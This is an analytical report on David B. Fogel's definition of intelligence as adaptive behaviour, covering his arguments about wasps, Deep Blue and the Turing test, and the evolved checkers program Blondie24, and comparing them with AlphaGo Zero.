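# David B. Fogel's definition of intelligence as adaptive behavior

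## What Fogel means by intelligence

David B. Fogel (born 1964) is an American engineer and a pioneer of evolutionary computation, a way of solving problems by imitating natural selection on a computer. Since the 1990s he has argued that a system is intelligent if it can adapt its behavior to meet its goals in a range of environments. By that standard, he considered species of wasp intelligent, but not Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

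Fogel earned his doctorate in engineering sciences at the University of California, San Diego, in 1992. A year later he and his father, Lawrence Fogel, founded Natural Selection, Inc., a family company in La Jolla, according to *La Jollan David Fogel invented Blondie*, a 2002 profile in the San Diego Reader. *David B. Fogel*, an entry in the online engineering history ETHW, lists him as the founding editor-in-chief of the *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. His best-known program, Blondie24, learned to play checkers at the level of human experts.

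In evolutionary computation, the programmer chooses how to represent a candidate solution (as a list of numbers, say) and creates a population of candidates that may be no better than guesses. The program copies them with small random changes, scores each one on the task, discards the low scorers and repeats the process with the survivors. Gary Fogel, David's younger brother and a biologist at the company, told the San Diego Reader that the technique makes no sense where nobody can rate one candidate against another. He showed the reporter a drug design run in which random-looking molecular shapes turned within a few minutes into a pair that fitted together like a key and a lock. He recommended the method for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one, and for problems that change while people are still working on them.

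### From father to son

The definition grew out of the work of David Fogel's father, Lawrence. He conceived what he called evolutionary programming in 1960, developed it in a 1964 doctoral thesis, and published it with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh as *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966). He held that intelligent behavior combines the ability to predict the environment with the ability to turn each prediction into a response that suits a given goal. He therefore evolved finite-state machines, simple automata that move among a fixed set of internal states as symbols come in, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. David Fogel recalls in *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, the abstract of a plenary lecture, that his father compared the program with graduate students on this task and that it did as well as they did or slightly better.

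David Fogel kept the goal and the environment in his definition but didn't mention prediction. In *Evolutionary computation toward a new philosophy of machine intelligence*, Fogel (1995) defined intelligence as the "capability of a system" to adapt in the way just described. The lecture abstract has "ability for a system", which means the same thing. He gave another version in a 1995 book review, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine intelligence, later quoted that version in their collection of definitions.

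The definition changed in substance only once, in *Blondie24* (2002), Fogel's popular book about the checkers program. Watts quotes the sentence from page 14 in the lecture slides *Intelligent Information Systems*, and there the capability belongs to a "decision-making system". Fogel had always held that intelligence requires decisions, so the added words only make a premise of his argument part of the definition. But they also make the definition easier to attack, because a critic can now ask where anything Fogel calls intelligent makes its decisions.

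### The argument for the definition

Fogel reached the definition through a chain of premises, which he set out in the first chapter of the 1995 book and repeated more briefly in the lecture abstract. The chain starts from decisions, because he thought nobody could sensibly discuss the intelligence of a thing that never makes any. He wrote that a decision arises "when available resources are allocated", provided that more than one allocation was possible. His account does not mention deliberation, awareness or reasons. A foraging animal makes a decision in this sense when it uses its energy on one patch of ground rather than another.

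Decisions in turn require a goal, because without one no allocation is better than any other. Fogel traces the goals of living things to natural selection. Organisms reproduce in a finite space and compete for what is in it, and those that do not behave in ways that keep them alive tend to disappear. Fogel (2006) writes in *Evolutionary Computation*, the third edition of the 1995 book, that evolution as a process has no purpose, yet survival is the first goal of everything that evolves. Other goals serve that one. A machine has no such history, and its makers may supply both its goals and its environments.

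Fogel includes the word "adapt" in his definition because, he claims, a machine whose responses are all wired in beforehand cannot learn or make decisions and so has no intelligence. This report calls such a machine a fixed system, meaning one whose rule for turning inputs into outputs no longer changes with experience.

A fixed system cannot learn, by definition. The claim that it cannot decide is harder to defend and does not follow from the earlier premises. A thermostat allocates fuel and a chess program allocates moves, and each has several options and a goal that its makers chose. Presumably Fogel thought that the wiring allows only one response to each input, so the options are only apparent. But the same reasoning would rule out decisions in many systems that learn. A learning program usually follows a fixed rule for updating itself, and anyone who knew the rule and the program's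 whole history could work out its next response. Unlike the thermostat, it changes its way of responding with experience. That difference is perhaps important, but it is a difference in learning rather than in deciding. It seems fairer to read the adaptation requirement as a separate premise than as something Fogel derived from the nature of decisions.

Fogel did not restrict the goals, and he set no lower limit on the range of environments. The range is more a matter of degree. At the end of the lecture abstract, he hoped for machines that may one day adapt across a range "commensurate with our own abilities", which implies that a system could be intelligent over a much narrower one. Elsewhere he classed systems as either intelligent or not, and he classed fixed systems as not intelligent, however well they performed.

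### The wasp and its species

Fogel's favorite illustration was a hunting wasp. The female digs a burrow, paralyzes a cricket with her sting, drags it home and lays her eggs beside it, so that the grubs hatch next to fresh food. Before taking the cricket inside, she leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way off during the inspection. Each time he did this, the wasp came out, put the cricket back at the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fogel thought the experiment showed that her behavior looks thoughtful but is a fixed routine. Harley, a computer scientist at Ryerson University in Canada, reports in his December 2002 review of the book, *Blondie24, Playing at the Edge of AI*, that Fogel considered the individual wasp to be like the "proverbial robot" and to have no intelligence.

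The species, however, does have intelligence in Fogel's sense. The wasp's early ancestors lacked the routine, and over many generations the line of descent acquired it and adjusted it as conditions changed. Fogel credited the cleverness to whatever had done the learning. He made the same point in the lecture abstract with frogs and insects, whose camouflage, poisons and mimicry all serve the goal of "avoiding being someone else's lunch". No individual frog or insect came up with these defenses, and if anything invented them, it was the evolving line.

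The anecdote is weaker than Fogel took it to be. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it from Fabre's observation of 1879 to the last empirical study he could find, from 1985, and concludes that the results contrast with the story's clear message. He calls the anecdote "old and questionable" and credits its fame to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. This weakens Fogel's example more than his definition. If individual wasps sometimes change their routine, they have some intelligence by Fogel's own standard, and he would need a different animal as his example of robotic behavior. But his judgments about which animals are intelligent depend on facts about behavior that a single experiment may not settle.

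### Lineage, individual, society

The wasp case makes sense only if learning can happen outside a brain, and Fogel held that it happens at three levels. A lineage learns through mutation and selection. An individual learns within its lifetime. A society learns when its members pass on what they have found out. Each needs a store of knowledge and a way to revise it when the environment changes. Harley summarizes the store as the gene pool for a species, the brain for an individual and the culture for a social group.

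A creature can therefore take part in learning at one level and not at another. The wasp, as Fogel describes her, carries knowledge that her lineage gained and adds nothing to it during her life. A person born into a literate society draws on all three stores. The scheme also explains how the Fogels could tell the San Diego Reader that cats, dogs, ant colonies and even colonies of computer programs may be intelligent. They required only that something in the system revise what the system knows.

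Fogel adopted his father's comparison between evolution and the scientific method to show that the process is the same at each level. A scientist forms hypotheses about part of the world, tests them against observation, keeps those that predict well, and modifies or combines them into new ones. In evolution, the organism corresponds to the hypothesis. Its body and behavior are in effect a guess about its surroundings, and survival is the test. Later generations inherit the successful guesses with variations, so the lineage comes to fit its surroundings more closely, much as a theory comes to fit the data.

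In an interview with the San Diego Reader, Gary Fogel also concluded that evolution itself is intelligent, then added, "that's a leap". It is a leap, because scientists often know why a prediction failed and choose the next hypothesis accordingly, while mutation does not depend on why the last variant died. The comparison between science and evolution supports the claim that evolution accumulates knowledge by trial and error, but it does not settle the dispute over whether trial and error is enough for intelligence.

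### Objections to calling evolution intelligent

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that people use the word "intelligence" partly to praise speed and efficiency, and that evolution takes so long that nobody sees it as intelligent, however wonderful its products. Fogel answers in *Evolutionary Computation* that his definition doesn't mention time and doesn't need to. Evolution looks slow in units of time that humans chose. Viruses evolve quickly, and a computer can run through generations even faster.

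That argument deals with speed better than with efficiency. Evolution gets its results through an enormous number of failures, and under a definition that ignores efficiency, a system counts as intelligent whether it needs ten trials or ten billion. Fogel could have added that speed enters his definition indirectly. A lineage that adapts more slowly than its surroundings change will fail to meet its goal there, so it can succeed in fewer environments. A slow adapter would then be less intelligent without being unintelligent, which is perhaps as much as Minsky's remark about ordinary usage can establish.

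Harley objects to the premise about decisions. Suppose, he writes, that the wind blows down every tree except one hardy specimen with good roots, and that a forest grows from this survivor. Selection and adaptation have both occurred, but he finds no decision by the trees or their environment. He concludes that neither a species of tree nor a species of wasp is intelligent by Fogel's own definition. He prefers the examples of an ape that decides to probe for termites with a stick, or a human being facing a new problem.

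Fogel could reply that a decision, in his thin sense, doesn't require the act of choosing that Harley is looking for. It requires only a goal, resources to allocate, and an outcome that could have been different. After the storm, light and soil that had gone to many trees went to the descendants of one. This meets the last two conditions, so it counts as a decision if a goal was also present.

This reply raises a problem, because the wind did the allocating and the wind is not part of the species. Fogel could count the trees and their surroundings together as the system that decides, but then it is unclear what environment that system is adapting to. An evolutionary program avoids this problem because its own code discards the weak candidates. Harley accepts the program that bred Blondie24 as artificial intelligence, partly because it decides which candidates to keep. His objection therefore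 applies to the claim about nature from which Fogel drew his engineering, not to the engineering itself.

Goals raise a similar problem. Fogel called evolution purposeless but still counted evolving lineages as systems with goals. These claims are consistent, because a purposeless process may produce creatures that have goals, and selection explains why surviving creatures behave as though they wanted to live. But this explains only the goal of the individual organism. The adaptation that Fogel calls intelligent belongs to the lineage, and selection among individuals does not reliably favor what is good for the lineage as a whole. His argument needs a single system that both has the goal and can adapt, but in the wasp's case the individual has the goal and the lineage adapts.

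A weaker definition of a goal would avoid this problem. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), proposed in 2016 that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way. Matuschak points out in *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on the proposal, that the idea is Dennett's. A biologist who predicts an insect's camouflage by asking what would help its lineage survive is treating the lineage as a system with a goal, and on this view the lineage has a goal simply because treating it that way is useful. The thermostat that troubled Sutton would probably qualify as well. Fogel could accept that, since a thermostat is fixed and doesn't meet his requirement to adapt. But then the requirements for decisions and goals exclude few systems, and his definition has to rely almost entirely on adaptation to distinguish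 intelligent systems from others.

### Definitions as tools

Several of these objections might not have troubled Fogel. According to Harley, he judged definitions by whether they were useful, not whether they were right. He wanted a definition to guide him in building something, and he blamed his field's lack of progress on researchers' failure to say what they were trying to build. His own definition gives such guidance. If intelligence needs a store of knowledge and a way of revising it, an engineer can start with a store of useless content and let variation and selection improve it, without an expert to say what belongs there.

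Harley accepts this attitude for a new term, or for one that a writer defines for local use, but doubts that it suits a word already in common use. The doubt seems right, and it limits what Fogel can do with his definition. If he offers it purely as a tool, he can decline to argue about whether a species of tree is "really" intelligent. But then he can't justifiably tell other people that their machines are not really intelligent, unless he can show that the property he picked out is the one they were after, or should have been.

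## Why Fogel denied that Deep Blue and imitation programs are intelligent

Fogel believed that his definition captured what his field had originally sought. Early researchers wanted machines as intelligent as people, he argued, but they never defined intelligence and so lost sight of their aim. In his lecture abstract, he recalls that many in the field were disappointed by the lack of success of the General Problem Solver, a late-1950s program meant to solve many kinds of problems. In place of a definition, researchers adopted the Turing test, which rewarded machines for behaving like people. No computer of the time could hold a convincing conversation, so researchers turned to building machines that could compete with people in narrow areas such as chess. They cared whether the moves were good and stopped caring how the machine produced them. Fogel considered Deep Blue the culmination of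 this process.

Chess fits this history poorly. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, points out that computer chess is older than the term "artificial intelligence", and that Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess in 1950. Alan Turing published his test in the same year, so Shannon is very unlikely to have turned to chess because the test had proved too hard. The test may still have encouraged researchers to measure progress by contests with people, but they would probably have built chess machines without it.

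### The man, the woman and the machine

Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as an "imitation game". A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them by typed messages and tries to identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

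Fogel took this description literally and held that the machine has to pass for a woman as often as a man can. Most later writers have reduced the game to telling a person from a machine. Harley reports that Fogel thought people had misquoted and misinterpreted the test almost from the start.

The opening of Turing's paper supports Fogel, but a later passage doesn't. When Turing restated his question for digital computers, he gave part A to the computer, with "the part of B being taken by a man". That version includes no woman, so the machine presumably has to pass for a man or simply for a human being. Turing didn't explain the change. The popular version of the test is therefore a fair reading of at least part of the paper.

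Fogel also claimed that Turing never said a machine that passed his test would be intelligent, and that Turing dismissed the issue as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing wrote those words about the question "Can machines think?", which he wanted to replace with the imitation game, and not about whether success in the game is evidence of intelligence. He considered the objection that a machine might think quite differently from a person and fail for that reason, and he answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. He seems to have regarded a pass as good evidence and a failure as weak evidence. Fogel is right that Turing didn't define intelligence, but he makes Turing sound more indifferent to the matter than he was.

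Fogel's main argument against the Turing test was that fooling an interrogator does not make a computer intelligent, just as it does not make the man in Turing's original game, who pretends to be a woman, into one. He concluded that the game is no more a test for intelligence than it is "a test for femininity".

The comparison works only if intelligence resembles being a woman in the relevant way. Typing the right answers doesn't make a man a woman, but someone who pretends to be good at arithmetic and gets every sum right for a whole afternoon is good at arithmetic. Fogel and the defenders of the test disagree about which of these intelligence is more like, so the comparison only illustrates his view, and he needs his definition to support it. Even under that definition, a determined interrogator could test for adaptation by inventing a new game, explaining its rules and seeing whether the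 other party gets better at it. Turing's format allows this but doesn't require it.

Blaming Turing for the programs that Fogel disliked would also be unfair. In the last part of his paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter can use intelligence to decide what to try next. This proposal is close to Fogel's own research program. If the test did send the field in the wrong direction, it was because readers overlooked this proposal.

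### A program that passed

In *Evolutionary Computation* (2006), Fogel saw no sign that any machine was close to passing the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a pass in 2025. They used what PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes as the standard three-party version, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time. After five minutes the judge had to say which was the person, so a program indistinguishable from a person would be chosen about half the time.

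The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games, meaning judges picked it as the human over the real person, when the researchers had instructed it to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 percent with the same persona, which is not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent and LLaMa won 38 percent. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. It won 23 percent, slightly more than the 21 percent for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that played without a persona. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, nobody using Turing's framework had previously found that judges took models for human as often as they did real people.

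Fogel could object that Turing's first version of the game had the judges look for a woman, not a human being, but Turing's own restatement makes this a minor complaint. More importantly, Fogel's argument implies that the result doesn't settle whether GPT-4.5 is intelligent, and some details of the study support him. A persona written by the researchers doubled the model's success rate, which suggests that the game measures likeness to a certain kind of person at least as much as ability. The judges' most common approach was also small talk, which requires little adaptation. None of this shows that the model lacks intelligence. To decide that by his own standard, Fogel would have to find out how it copes with changed environments, and five minutes of chat provide little evidence either way.

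The study is a bigger problem for Fogel's history of the field. He associated imitation with programmers who write down what people already know, but nobody wrote down the rules of conversation for GPT-4.5. Its developers trained it to predict human text well, then shaped its replies with further training. They aimed for humanlike output and got it through machine learning. Since developers can pursue imitation without hand-written knowledge, Fogel's objection to such knowledge needs its own argument.

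### Calculators, expert systems and credit

Fogel's simplest example of supplied knowledge was the calculator. In *Evolutionary Computation* he observes that a calculator answers difficult problems correctly, but that people put into it everything it "knows". It never learns anything new and has no skill outside arithmetic. He thought most of what researchers called artificial intelligence was the same kind of device on a larger scale. In *Blondie24*, as the San Diego Reader quotes it, he wrote that programs that cannot learn "merely recapitulate things we already know" and will never solve "the problem of how to solve problems".

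He meant this to apply above all to expert systems, programs that answer questions using facts and rules collected from human specialists. The best-known early example, Stanford University's MYCIN, used several hundred rules from physicians to recommend treatments for serious infections. Such programs can perform very well on the cases their builders had in mind. Fogel objected that they are brittle, meaning that they fail when the setting changes. He asked what would happen to a chess program if the king could suddenly move two squares. A human player would lose some games, notice which old habits had become dangerous and adjust. A program built on expert advice about the old game would keep following that advice until somebody rewrote the program.

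The new rule would have been especially hard to add to Deep Blue, because its designers had built the rules of movement into its chips. But the example counts less against programs that search than against programs that only look up advice. If an engineer gives a searching program the new rule, it can immediately work out many of the consequences, including attacks that no human expert has described, though its evaluation of quiet positions would still be based on the old game. A human player also has to be told about the new rule, so the fair comparison is between what each does afterwards. The human keeps improving with practice, while the program gains only what its search can find.

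Fogel also asked whether the program or the programmer should get the credit when a program of this kind does well. He credited the programmer and the experts whose knowledge the programmer had collected. This seems right for a calculator but is less obvious for Deep Blue, since none of its builders could have beaten Kasparov. They knew a method for finding good moves, but not the moves themselves. Fogel could reply that nobody knows the answer to a long multiplication before the calculator gives it either, and that knowing the method is what counts. This reply is reasonable, but it means that Deep Blue did more than repeat "things we already know" in the ordinary sense.

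Where a system's knowledge came from cannot decide whether it is intelligent. A medical student gets nearly everything she knows from teachers and books, and Fogel held that societies learn by passing on what their members have found out. The student differs from MYCIN because she can correct what she was taught when her patients don't respond as the books predict. So the argument about credit rests on the requirement that the system itself be able to change.

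### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue found most of its moves by search. It generated positions that could arise several moves ahead, scored each one, and then worked backwards on the assumption that Deep Blue would choose the highest-scoring option on its turns and Kasparov would choose the lowest-scoring option on his. This procedure is called minimax.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that moving its knight guarantees a score of at least 1. It then considers moving its bishop and finds a reply that would limit its score to −2. It can reject the bishop move without checking the other replies, because Kasparov would choose a different one only if it were worse for the machine. Korf traces minimax to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, and pruning and the scoring of unfinished games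 to AI research in the 1950s.

The scores came from an evaluation function, the part of a game program that gives a board position a number. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, describe it in *Deep Blue* (2002). Deep Blue's chips recognized about 8,000 patterns, many of which concerned matters such as king safety, and each pattern had a value that counted for or against the position. Fogel gave the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second. The designers treat that as the upper end of the range and report an average of 126 million during the 1997 match. Deep Blue could also consult a table of standard openings for the first few moves. Kasparov won the first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2, and Deep Blue won the second by 3½ to 2½.

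Sources disagree about whether a program or a person set the values in Deep Blue's evaluation function. Hoane remarked that automatic tuning never worked, which fits Fogel's view that people had put in all the knowledge. Harley refers to a program that adjusted the function's weights using many master-level games. The 2002 paper mostly supports Hoane's account. The Deep Blue team created the large majority of the features and weights by hand, but automated analysis helped them in two instances. One analysis identified features whose values fluctuated too much during a search. The other compared the program's preferences with expert play and led the team to revise some of the weights.

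Harley's account better fits Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. Its team had a program that fitted the evaluation function to about 868 grandmaster games, and last used it in the summer of 1988. Harley may have had this program in mind.

Fogel's verdict that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent doesn't depend on whether people or a program set its weights, although his description of it as a store of human knowledge partly does. Either way, Deep Blue couldn't revise the weights as it played. Its engineers could change it between games, but then the engineers were doing the learning. Harley accepts this division and counts the tuning program, but not Deep Blue, as artificial intelligence. Fogel similarly attributed intelligence to the wasp species but not to the individual wasp.

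### The dispute over Deep Blue

In a lecture abstract, Fogel calls Deep Blue no more intelligent "than a calculator, or a hammer". In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues extend the criticism to computer chess in general. They write that chess programs had improved steadily for five decades, but mainly because hardware got faster and programmers optimized their software, not because of real progress in artificial intelligence.

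In a list of frequently asked questions on its website, IBM also denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf wrote his paper to contest this denial. He thought IBM had confused artificial intelligence with the simulation of human thought, and he suspected that the company wanted to avoid a label with a poor reputation. He argued that if any technique deserves to be called AI, it is the combination of search and evaluation that Deep Blue used. He also complained that successful branches of AI, such as expert systems, tended to split off under new names, so the field kept only its failures and untested ideas.

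Korf's argument is about the field that produced Deep Blue. He rejects the premise that a technique belongs to artificial intelligence only if it produces something intelligent, or something that thinks like a person. He doesn't say that Deep Blue is intelligent, and he could accept Fogel's verdict that it isn't without changing his paper. He also gives some support to Fogel and his colleagues' account of the history. If the central ideas of chess programs were in place by the end of the 1950s, faster hardware and better engineering probably do explain much of the later improvement.

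The more direct challenge comes from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) agrees that the machine is "not actually intelligent", but only because it is so narrow. It cannot recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it has just won. He rejects the argument that it has no intelligence because it searches "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he argues, must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and brains presumably work that way too. Grandmasters are not aware of examining millions of positions, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. If a grandmaster's insight came from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, the same procedure would look just as blind on a computer.

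This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mere calculation can never amount to intelligence. It does not refute Fogel, whose own method relies on random changes and the removal of low scorers, which are about as blind as steps can be. McDermott's best-known comparison, that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like denying that airplanes fly because they don't flap their wings, fails against Fogel for a similar reason. Fogel required a machine to change its behavior when its environment changes, not to think as people do, and an observer can check that without knowing anything about the mechanism. His complaint that researchers had stopped caring about the mechanism is therefore a little misleading, because by his own definition their mistake was to look at the wrong results.

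Fogel's real disagreement with McDermott is over McDermott's conclusion that Deep Blue is "a little bit" intelligent. McDermott treats intelligence mainly as breadth, so a machine that knows a great deal about one small area has a little of it. He doesn't mention learning. He would presumably rate a machine that plays fifty different games superbly but never improves above one that plays only checkers but gets better with practice. Fogel would have to say that the first has no intelligence and that the second has some. He called Deep Blue brittle partly because it couldn't make even the first move in a game of checkers, but narrowness cannot be his main reason for denying that it is intelligent, since Blondie24 plays only checkers.

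So McDermott rejects the premise that a fixed system has no intelligence. His view is closer to ordinary usage, in which people call a machine clever for what it can do now. It also explains why the comparison with a hammer seems excessive, since Deep Blue, unlike a hammer, chose among many possible moves according to their likely consequences. Fogel gave no separate argument for reducing McDermott's "little bit" of intelligence to zero. He can point out that a fixed machine will be helpless when something happens that its builders did not foresee. That is a good reason to want machines that learn, and perhaps to value them more highly, but it is compatible with a fixed machine having a little intelligence.

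## Programs that learn without human expertise

Fogel responded to Deep Blue with a checkers program. In Flyover Labs' *E71* (2016), a podcast interview, he recalls that he was in Hawaii, evolving neural networks to help doctors read mammograms, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. He wanted to build a program that would start with the rules of chess and learn as much of the rest as possible by itself. He called Kumar Chellapilla, a graduate student in electrical engineering in San Diego. They had no funding and only one desktop PC, so they settled for checkers, a simpler game.

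In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. It could adjust only the weights of features that human experts already thought important, and Samuel hoped that somebody would write a program able to find its own features. Allen Newell, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, doubted that a win, loss or draw alone contains enough information for a program to learn from. According to Harley, Fogel set out to write the kind of program Samuel had hoped for, and to have it learn from only these results despite Newell's doubts.

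### One generation of Blondie24

Like Deep Blue, the program chose its moves by minimax search with pruning. Deep Blue's team wrote most of its evaluation function by hand, but Fogel and Chellapilla's was a neural network, a mathematical function in which numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, and the weights determine what the network computes.

Chellapilla and Fogel, in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, describe a network with 32 inputs, one for each square on which a piece can stand. An empty square counts as 0, the player's own checker as 1 and an opposing checker as −1. Kings have a larger value, K, which could also evolve. The first layer has 91 units, each covering one square section of the board, from three-by-three blocks to the whole board. Two further layers, of 40 and 10 units, combine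 the results into a score between −1 and 1. The network has 5,046 adjustable numbers, and Chellapilla and Fogel did not specify which arrangements of pieces were good.

The run began with 15 networks whose weights were small random numbers. In each generation, every network produced one offspring, a copy with random changes to all its weights. Each weight w had its own step size σ, which controlled how large the changes to that weight tended to be. The program changed the step size first and then the weight:

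σ′ = σ × exp(0.0839 × N)

w′ = w + σ′ × N

Here N is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Offspring inherited the step sizes along with the weights, so selection acted on both. A network with badly chosen step sizes would tend to have offspring that played badly.

Parents and offspring then competed. Each of the 30 networks played five games as red against opponents drawn at random from the population, so a generation took 150 games and a network played ten on average. The search normally covered two moves for each side. A win scored one point, a draw zero and a loss minus two. The program kept the 15 networks with the highest total scores and discarded the others. It gave the networks no feedback about single moves, or even about which games they had won.

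Thirty generations took about a week. Fogel and Chellapilla stopped after 840 generations, which took six months and roughly 126,000 games. Fogel told Flyover Labs that Windows NT hadn't crashed during that time.

### Playing against people

The two men then entered the best network's moves by hand in 165 games on a Microsoft gaming site. They didn't tell their opponents they were using a program, and only two said they suspected one. Some losing players swore at them. Fogel guessed that these were young men, so he renamed the account Blondie24 and invented a 24-year-old mathematics student who surfed and skied. The same players became very friendly.

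Chellapilla and Fogel report that the network won 94 games, drew 32 and lost 39. They estimated its rating at 2046, in the expert class, one below master. That was better than 99.61 percent of the rated players on the site, and Fogel puts it in the top 500 of more than 120,000. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) misreports the 99.61 percent as the share of games the network won, which was 57 percent. The network's best result was a win over a player rated 2173, but it lost all six games against opponents rated 2200 or higher.

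An earlier version had evolved for 100 generations and reached only Class B, two classes below expert. Its inputs didn't indicate that checkers is played on a two-dimensional board. Fogel and Chellapilla added the 91 sections to supply that information and also ran evolution for much longer. Because they changed both, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from evolution and how much from their better design.

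### What people supplied

The phrase "without human expertise" needs some qualification, because Fogel and Chellapilla supplied the rules, the search procedure and the layout of the network. They also made the search go deeper whenever a player had to jump, and fed the difference between the two sides' piece totals directly into the network's final unit.

They compare the networks' task to that of a person who has to play an unfamiliar game without knowing its object. The comparison exaggerates a little, because the program scored every won position 1 and every lost position −1, so the object was built in whenever the search reached the end of the game. The networks had to learn to judge all the earlier positions, which make up most of the game.

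The piece count was the more serious worry, because a program that only counts pieces can beat many people if it searches well. Chellapilla and Fogel tested this by playing the best network against such a program. When both searched eight plies ahead (four moves for each side), the network won 10 games, lost 1 and drew 3. They estimated its advantage at about 400 rating points. A second test gave both programs two minutes a move, which favored the piece counter because its simpler calculation let it search further. The network still won 8 games, lost 2 and drew 4.

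The first result is good evidence that the network had learned something beyond counting. The second is weaker than they suggest by calling it a decisive win, because by their own calculation equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 11 percent of the time. In both tests, a commercial checkers program also had to finish 12 of the 14 games because the two players had started moving back and forth endlessly.

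Nobody knows exactly what the network learned, since the knowledge is spread over thousands of weights. Harley mentions anecdotal evidence in Fogel's book that one of the features it discovered was mobility, the freedom to move one's pieces. The network may not have needed so many weights, since *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) notes that later researchers evolved very simple networks that also played checkers well. That makes Blondie24 less impressive as a feat of design, but it doesn't weaken Fogel's argument, which depends only on useful knowledge having come from the games.

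Human expertise still produced much stronger play. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, had a rating of 2814. It used features that people had chosen and tuned, and a database with the correct result for every position with eight or fewer pieces. Its creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, told the reporter James Glanz that human expertise had gone into it from the beginning (HPCwire, 2000). Fogel didn't claim that Blondie24 could compete with Chinook.

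For the chess program Blondie25, Fogel relaxed the ban on human knowledge. He and his colleagues started with an existing chess engine, the usual values for the pieces, tables of good and bad squares for each piece, and databases of openings and endgames. They added three small neural networks with random weights, covering the player's front two rows, the back two rows and the center of the board. Evolution could change the piece values, the tables and the networks. The best player from ten separate runs of 50 generations had an estimated rating of 2437, 371 points above the program they had started with. It also beat Pocket Fritz 2.0, a commercial program of master strength, by nine wins to two with one draw. Blondie25 is evidence that evolution can improve on the knowledge experts supply, but not that a program could have learned chess without it.

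### When the learning stops

Christopher Welty, a computer scientist at Vassar College, told Glanz that Deep Blue was predictable: "given the exact same game, it would play the same way twice". He said Fogel's program could adapt without human help. The program that ran for six months did adapt this way, but the network that played on the internet was as fixed as Deep Blue. Because the network learned nothing during the 165 games, Chellapilla and Fogel could calculate its rating by shuffling the games into 5,000 different orders and averaging the results.

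Harley concludes that Blondie "is not in fact the intelligence". She could play a million games without getting any better, which puts her in the same position as the individual wasp. He attributes the intelligence to the evolutionary program that bred her.

Fogel counts a neural network as intelligent only if it learns. He regards one with fixed weights as just another rule-based system, even though its rules take the form of weights and no person wrote them. By this standard, the network that he and Chellapilla had when they ended the run was a product of intelligence but was not itself intelligent.

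This is consistent, but it changes the contrast with Deep Blue. If the rules of checkers changed so that the first player to lose all his pieces won, the finished Blondie24 would keep protecting its pieces, and would be at least as brittle as Deep Blue. Fogel and Chellapilla could put the new rule into the simulator and restart evolution, and after some months they would probably have a good player of the new game. IBM's engineers could also have rebuilt Deep Blue for a new form of chess. Fogel's method of building a program has a real advantage, which the finished program does not share, because he and Chellapilla would need to know only the new rule, whereas IBM's team would also have had to work out what good play looks like.

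### AlphaGo and learning from scratch

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* likens its design to Blondie24's, because both use a neural network to score positions for a search. But AlphaGo's networks were much larger, and DeepMind trained them by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

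That November, Fogel told Flyover Labs that the victory was significant and had come sooner than he and most of his colleagues expected. He also thought that AlphaGo still contained a lot of human knowledge, such as openings from grandmasters. He was right that the program drew on human knowledge, since DeepMind had first trained it to predict human players' moves in about 30 million positions. He said of machines that learn without such help that "we still have a long way to go".

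*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (October 2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned only by playing itself. Its network learned to predict which moves the search would prefer in each position and who would eventually win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced that December, applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program.

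These results are stronger evidence for the idea behind Blondie24 than Blondie24 itself was. Fogel had held that a program could do without expert advice if it had the rules, a search and the results of its own games. DeepMind's programs did so without even being given a piece count, and they beat programs that relied heavily on human knowledge, which Blondie24 never did. The same method mastered three games, so the learning process also adapted to a wider range of environments than Fogel's had.

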